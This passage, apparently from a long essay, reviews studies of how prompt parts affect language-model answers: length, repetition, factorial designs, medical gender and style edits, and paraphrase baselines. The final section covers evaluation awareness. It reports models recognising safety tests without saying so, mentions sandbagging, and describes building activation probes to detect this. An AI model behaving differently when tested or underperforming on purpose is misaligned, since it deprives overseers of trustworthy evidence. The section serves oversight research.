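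An earlier paper, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), concluded that length does harm by itself. It found that accuracy still fell as the prompt grew when the filler was replaced with blank space, though on one task GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors at any length. Accuracy also fell when the filler was masked, which blocks the model from using it at all. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* disputes what masking shows, because masked words still take up positions in the prompt and the model has to work across a long gap of a kind it never saw in training. In a search task with 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did no harm.

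Adding blank space, neutral sentences or masked text therefore changes more than the prompt's length. The prompts in these tests were also far longer than the few hundred words a person might type into a chatbot.

Repeating the question adds length without adding information, and it can improve accuracy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that sending each prompt twice in a row raised the accuracy of every model tested when the models answered without reasoning first. On a task built for the study, which asks for the name at a given position in a list, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not improve accuracy, so the extra length did not cause the gain.

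Repetition probably helps because a language model processes text in order and cannot use later words when it processes earlier ones. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options before the question, the model cannot use the question when it first processes the options. It can when it processes the second copy, and repetition did help more when the options came first. The benefit may be small for a model that writes out its reasoning, because the model can restate the question as it works. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports that repeating the question raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B by an average of 3.1 points across five question sets when the prompt demanded a direct answer, but by only 0.7 points with the default prompts.

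So a longer prompt can help without telling the model anything new. Some of the irrelevant prompts found by search also did this. If answers improve after a user adds a paragraph, the paragraph may only have repeated something the model handled badly the first time.

### Worked examples with random labels

Researchers have also studied which parts of worked examples help. A prompt for sorting film reviews might include 16 reviews, each correctly labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) tested how much the correct labels matter by replacing them with labels drawn at random from the same set. Accuracy usually fell by no more than about 5 points, even on GPT-3, the largest model tested.

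Further ablations suggested that the examples helped by showing the kind of input text, the possible labels and the format of the answer. A worked example thus combines several features, and for these models the correct label, which people notice most, helped less than the other features.

Later work narrowed this conclusion. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that the effect of correct labels varied widely between tasks and setups, so a small average loss could hide cases where they mattered a lot. Random labels are also a mild intervention, because with two options about half of them are still correct, which makes the examples uninformative rather than misleading. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels instead. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, but the largest ones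 followed the reversed labels and scored worse than guessing. Large models evidently could learn from the labels, but the random labels had no consistent pattern to learn.

### Parts that don't add up

The effects of the single parts don't add up to the whole gap, so a statement such as "context accounts for 46% of the gap" doesn't mean that the other parts account for the remaining 54%. On the smaller Gemma model, the effects of the five single parts in the table add up to 0.06 points, or about 3% of the gap. On the larger model they add up to 0.54 points, less than half of it.

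Some of the missing gain comes from parts outside those five, such as the second example. The JSON requirement explains more of it. Adding JSON to the minimal prompt lowered the larger model's accuracy by 0.82 points. The rich prompt also requires JSON, so if the penalty were the same there, removing the requirement should recover about 0.8 points. Philippov and colleagues first removed the WordNet codes from the rich prompt, which raised accuracy by 0.05 points. Removing the JSON requirement as well brought the total gain to 0.11, which leaves about 0.06 points for JSON.

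An experimenter who only added parts to the minimal prompt would conclude that JSON is harmful, and one who only removed parts from the rich prompt would conclude that it makes no difference. Running an ablation in both directions takes little effort and shows whether a part's effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

Testing two parts of a prompt together shows whether they can substitute for each other. On the smaller model, adding the surrounding sentences raised the score by 0.91 points, adding the synonyms raised it by 0.72, and adding both raised it by 1.54, close to the sum of 1.63. If both had supplied the same clue, the combined gain would have stayed near 0.91. The surrounding sentences and the synonyms therefore seem to help with mostly different items.

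The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in the 1930s that a series of single-factor experiments throws "no light whatever" on interactions (quoted in Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*). He also thought that a conclusion has a wider basis when the experimenter has varied the other ingredients than when they stayed fixed. If synonyms help across many versions of a prompt, they are more likely to help in the next version than if they had been tested in only one.

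A full factorial test of the rich prompt would have been affordable. The two prompts differ in at least eight respects, and testing every combination of eight differences on 4,861 items would take 256 prompts and about 1.24 million answers. This would cost less than $45 on Gemma 4 31B without reasoning, at the price the researchers give for the rich prompt. On Claude Opus 4.8 it would cost about $6,500, so it would make more sense to test a planned fraction of the combinations. Walwyn and colleagues describe a medical example in which researchers tested six changes to the feedback health staff receive, using 32 of the 64 possible combinations.

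### Format, persona and urgency in code generation

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a full factorial experiment, testing all 27 combinations of three factors that often appear together in commercial prompts. The format instruction was absent, required JSON, or required XML. The persona was absent, a generic developer, or an expert with 15 years of experience. The urgency text was absent, moderately stressed the task's importance, or described an emergency in which the user could lose their job.

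They gave every combination to five OpenAI models with the 164 Python problems of HumanEval+, where a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's hidden tests. Each model answered each problem once per combination. The table shows the average score for each level of format and urgency, across all levels of the other two factors. (The fifth model, o3-mini, behaved differently.)

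| Model | No format | JSON | XML | No urgency | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 76.6% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 81.0% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.2% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

XML and urgency were associated with higher scores on the two GPT-4o models, but nothing made much difference to the GPT-4.1 models' scores. The choice of persona changed each model's average by at most 1.7 points.

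Testing an instruction by itself can give a different result from averaging its effect over many combinations. When JSON was the only addition, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 73.8% to 79.3%, but averaged over all the combinations, JSON prompts scored 2.7 points lower than prompts with no format instruction. Both figures are correct, and the difference shows that JSON's effect depended on what else was in the prompt. Medical researchers also have to choose between these two measures, as Walwyn and colleagues explain. A trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in a 2×2 design. The researchers wanted to know what each drug does by itself, and could use the average over the other drug only by assuming that the two did not interact.

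### What the interaction formula measures

Jadhav and colleagues looked for interactions by predicting the score for each combination of all three factors. They started from the plain prompt's score and added the effect that each part had by itself:

gap = actual score − (plain prompt + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency)

On GPT-4o-mini, the largest gap between predicted and actual scores came from combining JSON with the expert persona and moderate urgency. This prompt was predicted to score 85.4% but scored 73.2%, a gap of −12.2 points. All eight combinations of three parts scored below their predictions on this model, by an average of 7.6 points. The average gap was −4.2 points on GPT-4o and slightly positive on the GPT-4.1 models. The researchers call this gap the three-way interaction and conclude that constraints which seem harmless individually can hurt performance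 when combined.

But the gap is the sum of the three-way interaction and all three two-way interactions. If format and urgency interact, for example, their interaction affects the score with all three factors but not the additive prediction. The three-way interaction alone is the amount by which a two-way interaction changes when the third factor is present.

The published figures are enough to separate the factors for GPT-4o-mini. To keep the table small, each row averages the two active levels of each factor, so "format" means the average of JSON and XML.

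| Parts in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Format | 80.2% |
| Persona | 70.7% |
| Urgency | 82.6% |
| Format and persona | 78.5% |
| Format and urgency | 79.0% |
| Persona and urgency | 80.6% |
| All three | 78.4% |

Without a persona, format alone adds 6.4 points and urgency alone adds 8.8, so using both would give 89.0% if their effects were additive. The actual score is 79.0%, an interaction of −10.0 points. With a persona in every prompt, the starting score is 70.7%, format adds 7.8 points and urgency adds 9.9. The additive score would be 88.4%, but the actual score is 78.4%, so the interaction is again −10.0 points.

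The persona makes no difference to the interaction between format and urgency, so the average three-way interaction is about zero. The other two pairs have small positive interactions of 1.4 and 1.1 points. Adding these to the −10.0 gives −7.5, which matches the published −7.6 apart from rounding. An engineer could have found the whole problem by testing format and urgency as a pair.

### Failures or overlapping gains

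The same table gives reason to doubt that "degradation" is the right word. With all three parts, GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.4%, which is below the additive prediction but better than the 73.8% it scored with the plain prompt. Even the worst combination, which fell 12.2 points short of the prediction, resulted in 120 solved problems, compared with 121 for the plain prompt. Jadhav and colleagues translate the 12.2 points into about 20 additional failures per 164 problems, but these are additional relative to the prediction, not to the plain prompt.

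They also compared that combination directly with simpler prompts. It led to 16 fewer solved problems than extreme urgency alone (p = 0.004) and 10 fewer than JSON alone (p = 0.076). The first comparison is between the best of six single additions and the worst of the three-part combinations, so its p-value overstates the evidence. Still, adding JSON and a persona to a prompt that already has urgency text might well reduce accuracy.

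Overlap could explain much of the pattern. Format and urgency each raise the score well above the plain prompt's, but the two together do about as well as format alone. Redundant parts produce this result, as with the two sentences about the landlord, because the second part has little left to fix after the first.

Both parts might help by fixing the same weakness in the plain prompt. That prompt contained only the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, with no request to write the code. The fifth model, o3-mini, scored 59.8% with this prompt and at least 77% with every other one, including those that added only a persona or only urgency text. The researchers attribute this pattern to the model's hidden reasoning, for which a required format might be a useful template. That would not explain why a persona alone helped so much. Perhaps, with the plain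 prompt, the model sometimes didn't return a complete function, or the software failed to find the code in its reply. If the GPT-4o models had the same problem to a lesser degree, almost any added instruction might have helped, and a second one would have added little. Adding "Write the complete function" to all 27 prompts would test this.

The formula is also very sensitive to the plain prompt's score. Every predicted effect is a difference from that score, so the score enters the final gap twice. If the plain prompt happened to solve five problems too few, which is about 3 points, all eight gaps would be about 6 points too negative. The shortfall in all eight combinations is therefore much weaker evidence than eight separate results would be. Predictions can also be too high to reach. For GPT-4o, some of the predictions with XML reached 94.5%, higher than any model scored in the study,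 so a shortfall was likely however the parts interacted.

These problems weaken the claim that three-part prompts fail in a way that tests of two parts would miss. But a prompt's parts can still have different effects together than separately, so a developer should test the prompt she will actually use.

### Asking the model which part mattered

Because ablations take time, a user may instead ask the model which part of the prompt shaped its answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests how accurate such accounts are. A separate model divides a prompt into three components. The researchers then remove each component in turn, collect new answers and compute the flip rate, here the share of answers that differ from the original. The component with the highest flip rate counts as the most influential. In a separate conversation, they show the model being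 tested the full prompt and ask which component, if removed, would most change its answer.

In one example, Kalinda and her mother are working on a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many, and the question is how many hours they will need. The correct answer is one hour. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a smaller number even if the calculation suggests otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7 answered each version of the prompt five times.

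| Component removed | Answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | |
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

The model was asked which part of the prompt mattered most, and it named the instruction to give a smaller number. None of its five original answers had followed that instruction, so removing it changed nothing. Users make a similar mistake when they credit the most noticeable part of a prompt for the result.

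The example also shows limits of the measure. The calculation needs the puzzle's size and the working speeds, yet removing them changed only one answer in five, because without them the model usually guessed one hour. Removing the request for hours mostly changed the answer from 1 to 60, the same length of time in minutes. A flip rate measures how often the recorded answer changes, which doesn't always reflect how much the model relied on a component. The procedure can also miss redundant parts because it removes one component at a time.

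Zeng and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 examples each. On average, the models named an accepted component 81% of the time. Across three rewordings of the question, this average stayed between 79% and 82%.

Guessing at random among three components scores higher than 33% because ties count as correct. If no removal changes the answer, all three components tie and any choice is accepted. Ties are common because the researchers by default collect only one answer for each version of a prompt. In an invented set of 100 examples where all three components tie in 60, random guessing would get those 60 right and about 13 of the other 40, for a score of about 73%. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of a simple rule that always gives the same answer. After that correction, the best of 18 models scored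 only 0.147 out of a maximum of 1, averaged over nine kinds of question about its own behavior.

Models also misjudge whether a single sentence will affect their answers. One arithmetic problem was to find Grace and Alex's combined weight, given Grace's weight and how Alex's compared with it. The correct answer was 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one less than the correct figure. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. When shown both versions and asked whether the note would change their answer, both models replied that it would not.

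Even when a model correctly identifies which part of a prompt helped, it may not be drawing on special access to its own workings. Zeng and colleagues trained small models to predict flip rates and found that a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model itself could. A good prediction may rest on general knowledge of how language models respond to prompts, which another model or an experienced user could also have. A user can check a model's account by deleting the part it identified and running both versions of the prompt several times.

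## Patient gender and writing style in medical questions

Replacing part of a prompt shows how that part affected the model's answer only if the edit changed nothing else. This matters a great deal when the edit changes a patient's gender, because people may take a different answer as proof that a medical model is biased.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, tested whether models' treatment recommendations depend on a patient's gender or writing style. Half of their 100 cases were GPT-4-written summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and half were posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer health questions. They left out cases that involved pregnancy or conditions such as ovarian cancer, then had Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, edit each remaining case in four ways.

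| Edit | Instruction to the editing model |
|---|---|
| Gender swap | Swap the gender and change nothing else |
| Gender removal | Remove gender markers and change nothing else |
| Uncertain | Add hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe" |
| Colorful | Add exclamations and words such as "wow" and "really" |

Four models, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, answered three yes-or-no questions about every version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test or a referral. For each text, three medical students answered the same questions, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

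Gourabathina and colleagues compared the models with the students by mutual information, which measures how much the answers to the original texts reveal about the answers to the edited ones:

mutual information = Σ P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here *a* is the answer to the original text, *b* is the answer to the edited one, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The students had higher mutual information than the models for nearly all edits and questions. The researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence human experts. (In a separate test, the students changed their answers more than the models did when GPT-4 had turned a case into a dialogue or a summary.)

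But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. In an invented example, a model recommends a test for 98 of 100 patients and gives the same answers after the edit, so its mutual information is 0.10. Doctors who recommend the test for 50 of the 100 and then change 20 of their answers, ten in each direction, score higher, at 0.19, even though they were less consistent. The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended resources, so some of their low scores could come from one-sided answers.

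### Gender swaps compared with paraphrases

The reanalysis in *Compared to What?* raises a different problem, which Yang and colleagues first illustrate with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, after removing those where gender matters clinically. They swapped every gendered word in each question. Separately, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of the original, changing about as many tokens as the swap had. The table shows how often each edit changed the answers of two models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

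| Model | Gender swap | Paraphrase | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (8B) | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| Larger (70B) | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The paraphrase changed almost as many of the smaller model's answers as changing the patient's gender did, so most of the 14.9% probably reflects the model's general sensitivity to wording. A researcher who saw only the 14.9% might conclude that the model bases one diagnosis in seven on the patient's gender.

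On the larger model, the gender swap changed about 13 more answers than the paraphrase, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. The two results don't really conflict, because both models could have a gender effect of 1 or 2 percentage points beyond that of the paraphrase, which is much less than 14.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the p-values, is about −1.8 to 3.4 points on the smaller model and −0.1 to 2.9 on the larger one.

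### Why "the effect of gender" has no single value

Suppose a case begins "A 45-year-old man arrives with his wife." To make the patient female, an experimenter could write "a woman arrives with her husband" or "a woman arrives with her wife", or keep the sentence and add "Correction: the patient is female" at the end. The first edit also changes the companion's gender, the second changes the couple from mixed-sex to same-sex, and the third adds a correction that may make the record look unreliable. If these edits raised the chance that a model recommends a visit by 6, 1 and 3 percentage points (invented numbers), "the effect of gender" could mean any of the three.

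This is the formal version of the compound treatment problem. Causal inference researchers use the term *treatment variation irrelevance* for the assumption that every way of delivering a treatment leads to the same outcome. Without this assumption, a question such as "What is the effect of gender on the answer?" is ill-defined, because it doesn't specify which edited prompt to compare with the original. Yang and colleagues point out that even when the edit is definite, such as replacing one word, it remains unclear how much of the result comes from gender and how much from the words that express it.

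As with politeness, an experimenter can limit the edit to one exact wording or check that the effect holds across many. A third option, from work on causal inference, is to estimate the average effect over different versions of the edit. Yang and colleagues do this and compare the average with the effect of harmless rewording. They acknowledge that the result describes the particular wordings they used, not gender itself.

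### The test step by step

Their procedure has five steps.

1. Make the targeted edit and measure its size, which is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original while changing about the same share of tokens. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If it failed, the researchers generally used the closest attempt that did not exceed the target.
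3. Give the original, the edited text and the paraphrase to the model under test, and record the probability it assigns to each possible answer.
4. Compute how far the targeted edit moved these probabilities from the original, and how far the paraphrase did.
5. Subtract the second figure from the first for every case, and test whether the average difference is greater than zero.

The second step matters because larger edits change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 6% of its answers about managing at home when the paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%.

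For the fourth step, the researchers mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the answer probabilities before and after an edit, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) / M(k)]

where *k* runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The quantity to test for case *i* is

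Δᵢ = JSD(originalᵢ, targeted editᵢ) − JSD(originalᵢ, paraphraseᵢ)

and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether its average is above zero.

Suppose a model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after a gender swap, but only to 0.93 after a paraphrase. The divergences are about 0.021 and 0.001, so their difference, Δ, is 0.020. The flip rate is zero under both edits, because "yes" is still the more likely answer each time. If this happened in every case, the model would clearly be responding to the swap, but an experimenter who counted only changed answers would find no effect. In simulations, the divergence detected moderate effects almost every time in some conditions where the flip rate rarely did.

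The drawback is that the divergence requires the model's probabilities. Companies don't always provide these, and the researchers give Claude as an example.

### The reanalysis of MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues applied the test to the 100 cases and four edits from MedPerturb, using two sizes of Llama 3.1. The four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests against the matched paraphrases. They required a p-value below about 0.004 because they were running so many tests.

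Only five tests were significant, all for the colorful edit on the smaller model, and no test of a gender edit was. Three of the five concern managing at home and two concern visits, so it may be clearer to count them as effects in 2 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The larger effect was substantial, with the colorful edit reversing 17 percentage points more answers about managing at home than the paraphrase did.

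The result depends heavily on the baseline. The researchers also tried a simpler one that added a fixed sentence to the start of each case: "A family member came with me to the appointment." Both style edits had many significant effects against this baseline, even on the larger model. But the style edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained, while the fixed sentence added only a few. The gender edits, which are small, again had no significant effect.

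Compared with repeated runs of the original prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations showed an effect, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Only two of those 14 exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The researchers acknowledge that some of this drop may come from differences between the two statistical tests, but it shows that ruling out random variation between runs is not enough.

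Newer studies still rely on that weaker control. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests how a patient's social circumstances affect a model's rating of urgency. It compares ratings of the same case with and without a block headed "Additional Patient Context", which contains one phrase about a topic such as access to care. The models ran with random sampling switched off, and the paper attributes the remaining differences to the added context. But the block adds a heading and extra text as well as a social fact. Testing the same block with a phrase such as "The patient arrived on a Tuesday" would show how much the heading and extra text affect the rating.

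### Can the test detect a real effect?

A test that rarely detects an effect might be too weak. Yang and colleagues checked for this by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The answers changed in 87% of cases on the smaller Llama model and 96% on the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. Making the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect.

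A harder check used short professional biographies of professors and nurses. Two Qwen3 models had to name each person's profession, and the researchers expected them to associate men with the higher-status job. The directional measure was the change in the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, enough to reduce an even chance of "professor" to 38%. The models were usually so confident that their answer stayed the same, so the swap changed less than 1 percentage point more answers than the paraphrase did. The divergence and the directional measure both detected the bias clearly.

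The biography result shows that the method can find a real gender effect, but that test used 4,472 biographies, while the MedPerturb test used only 100 medical cases. The divergence on the larger Qwen model had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to roughly 8 standard errors. With 100 biographies, the same effect would be only about 1.2 standard errors, well below the MedPerturb threshold of about 2.7, and a test of that size would detect it less than one time in ten. The MedPerturb results therefore cannot rule out a gender bias as large as the one in the biographies. Yang and colleagues list the small medical datasets as a limitation and say that a null result need not mean there is no effect.

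### Similar amounts of change in different directions

The divergence also doesn't measure the direction of a change. Suppose a model has a 50% probability of recommending a visit for each of four patients. Making the patient female raises the probability to 60% in all four cases, while a paraphrase raises it to 60% in two cases and lowers it to 40% in the other two. Every change produces the same divergence, so Δ is zero in all four cases, even though the gender edit produces a consistent 10-point difference between men and women and the paraphrase produces no difference on average.

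Gourabathina told MIT News, in an interview about related work, that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful to patients than recommending an unnecessary one. A consistent bias would expose one group to the worse error more often, while random changes would spread it across all patients.

The MedPerturb reanalysis did not include the directional measure that worked well on the biographies. That measure suits gender swaps because every swap goes either from male to female or from female to male. It would also need less data. Its result for the biographies had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the effect would probably have been over 3 standard errors even with 100 texts.

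They also reanalyzed DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, in which the person's age, race and gender vary. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from paraphrasing. The tests compared how far the answers moved, but not whether they moved in the same direction. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds as often as they lowered them, an average shift of 1.00 would still be evidence of different treatment by race. Comparing the average signed change under each edit would settle this.

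### Paraphrases that change the facts

The baseline also assumes that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. One of the Reddit posts comes from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. To match the gender swap, GPT-5.2 changed a single word, turning her "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. This may make the symptom sound slightly worse, which could reasonably affect a recommendation more than her gender does.

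The colorful edit of the same post was nearly four times as long as the original, so its paraphrase had to be long too. GPT-5.2 reached that length partly by adding things the patient had not said. It described the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and had her ask whether to consider it urgent.

When paraphrases change the facts, the answers change for legitimate reasons and the baseline becomes too high for the edit under test, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Paraphrases that are smaller than the edit cause the opposite error by setting the baseline too low. Only 43 of the 196 largest edits had a paraphrase of matching size, and the rest had paraphrases that were too small, usually because the target was so large. The comparison is therefore more reliable for the gender edits, where 196 of 200 paraphrases matched, than for the style edits.

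A better baseline would use several paraphrases of each case, with doctors checking them for changes in clinical content. To test a gender swap, the experimenter could also paraphrase only words that don't describe symptoms. If these paraphrases changed the answers less than "fairly intense" does, a small effect of gender might become visible.

### A follow-up study with physicians

The four researchers behind MedPerturb do not appear to have published a direct reply to the reanalysis. In September 2026, they and a fifth researcher published a larger study of the same question, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Sense and Sensitivity* tested five models on 6,232 texts and collected answers from ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. It used gentler style edits, with at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence. It does not cite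 the reanalysis or include a paraphrase baseline.

The study again concludes that models are more sensitive than physicians to gender and tone. The table shows how often physicians and three of the models were right about whether the patient needs a visit. The right answer is the majority view of three physicians who read the original text.

| | Original | Gender swap | Gender removal | Colorful | Uncertain |
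|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 87.8% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% | 61.8% | 59.0% |

The DeepSeek model lost between 21 and 24 points under every edit. If it were responding to gender, swapping the gender, removing it and adding a few hedges would be unlikely to have such similar effects. Something common to all the edited texts would explain the pattern better. For example, GPT-4o wrote every edited version and may have made other small changes. The mix of cases also differs, at least for the style edits, which the researchers applied only to texts with a patient's own message. Having GPT-4o rewrite each case without changing the patient's gender or the tone would test whether the rewriting itself lowers the score.

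To check whether the edits changed the clinical facts, *Sense and Sensitivity* repeats the analysis with only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the edit. Averaged over all questions and edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy, Qwen lost 13.0 and the DeepSeek model lost 14.2. These losses make it less likely that the models were responding sensibly to new clinical information. Yang and colleagues could use the same check on their paraphrases.

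The physicians' accuracy hardly changed in these cases, but this is weak evidence that they are stable, because the researchers selected the cases in which the physicians' majority view did not change. In the full results, which are more informative, the physicians lost less accuracy than most of the models.

The follow-up and the reanalysis can both be right. A model that changes its answer after almost any rewording is less reliable than a physician who doesn't, whether or not the model is especially sensitive to gender. The 14.1% flip rate for paraphrases on MedQA is worrying in a system that might advise patients. But a general sensitivity to wording needs a different remedy, since training a model to ignore gender would do little to reduce it. To compare models and physicians fully, researchers would also have to show physicians the paraphrases, which neither study did.

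### Averaging over the surrounding text

The paraphrase baseline shows whether an edit changes answers more than rewording does, but it does not give the size of an attribute's own effect. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define that effect as an average over variations of the rest of the text:

isolated effect = average of (outcome with the attribute − outcome without it), over the same range of surrounding texts

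They contrast this with the natural effect, which also includes whatever usually accompanies the attribute. Suppose 80% of colorful patient messages mention severe pain, but only 40% of plain ones do. Suppose also that a model recommends a visit for 90% of patients with severe pain and 50% of the others, regardless of style. It recommends a visit after 82% of colorful messages and 66% of plain ones. The natural effect of colorful language is therefore 16 percentage points, while its isolated effect is zero.

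A researcher using existing texts can't observe the same message with and without the attribute. Lin and colleagues measure features of the surrounding text and give extra weight to texts whose style is unusual given those features, such as plain messages about severe pain. This makes the surrounding text similar, on the measured features, between texts with and without the attribute. They combine this weighting with a model that predicts the outcome from the text.

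They tested the method on Amazon reviews, using an artificial measure of helpfulness. They had built the measure from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. When they estimated one category's effect and accounted for only two of the other nine, the estimate could be far from the true value, but it moved closer as they accounted for more.

No such complete list of features exists for real text. In a test on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, every estimate's confidence interval included both zero and the result of the clinical trial used for comparison.

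Controlling for more detail about the text does not solve this, because a full description of a message also reveals whether it is colorful, which leaves no comparable plain messages. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, propose removing information about the attribute being studied before using the description as a control. In simulations with known effects, this gave more accurate estimates than using the full description.

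### Rewriting twice

Using a language model to rewrite the texts may have side effects, as it may have had in the DeepSeek results. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple way to cancel these effects. It studies how an attribute such as length or sentiment affects the scores from reward models, which rate other models' answers and help to train those models.

The usual approach compares an original text with a rewrite that lacks the attribute. But GPT-4o, which did their rewriting, also tended to correct typos, so the comparison mixes the attribute with the corrections. Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, and then compare the two rewrites:

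effect = score(attribute removed, then restored) − score(attribute removed)

Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so both have the corrections. The original drops out of the calculation.

They tested this on film reviews by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a review's score, an effect that should be zero. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One began "It wsa great to see smoe" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. It then restored "It was", and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, and the double-rewrite estimate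 stayed close to zero.

The method assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions of rewriting, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Fixing typos probably satisfies the first assumption, but making a patient's message colorful and then plain again might not, because GPT-4o could exaggerate the pain when adding emphasis and tone it down when removing emphasis. That difference would remain in the comparison, and a researcher would have to read the rewritten messages to find it.

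## Do probes detect that a model knows it is being tested?

Confounding can also mislead researchers when they study a model's internal activations as well as its answers. One example is research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it.

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model has a chance to blackmail someone in a simulated company and declines. If it declined because it recognized the test, the developer has learned little about what it would do in a real company. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous skills. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests AI systems for deception, warns that awareness of being tested undermines the evidence from safety tests and becomes harder to detect as models improve.

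Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Reading awareness directly from the model's activations would avoid both problems.

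### How researchers build the probe

A probe is a simple classifier or direction used to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers usually build a probe for evaluation awareness in four steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts, one that suggests a test and one that suggests ordinary use.
2. Run the model on both and record its activations at one layer. (A language model processes text through a series of layers, each with its own activations.)
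3. Average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract: direction = average for test prompts − average for ordinary prompts.
4. For a new prompt, measure how far its activations point in that direction. A higher score means the prompt looks more like a test to the probe.

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' pairs, both prompts contain the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and differ only in whether the model's reply is (A) Yes or (B) No. They built probes for all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, then tried them on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labeled as tests and half as ordinary use.

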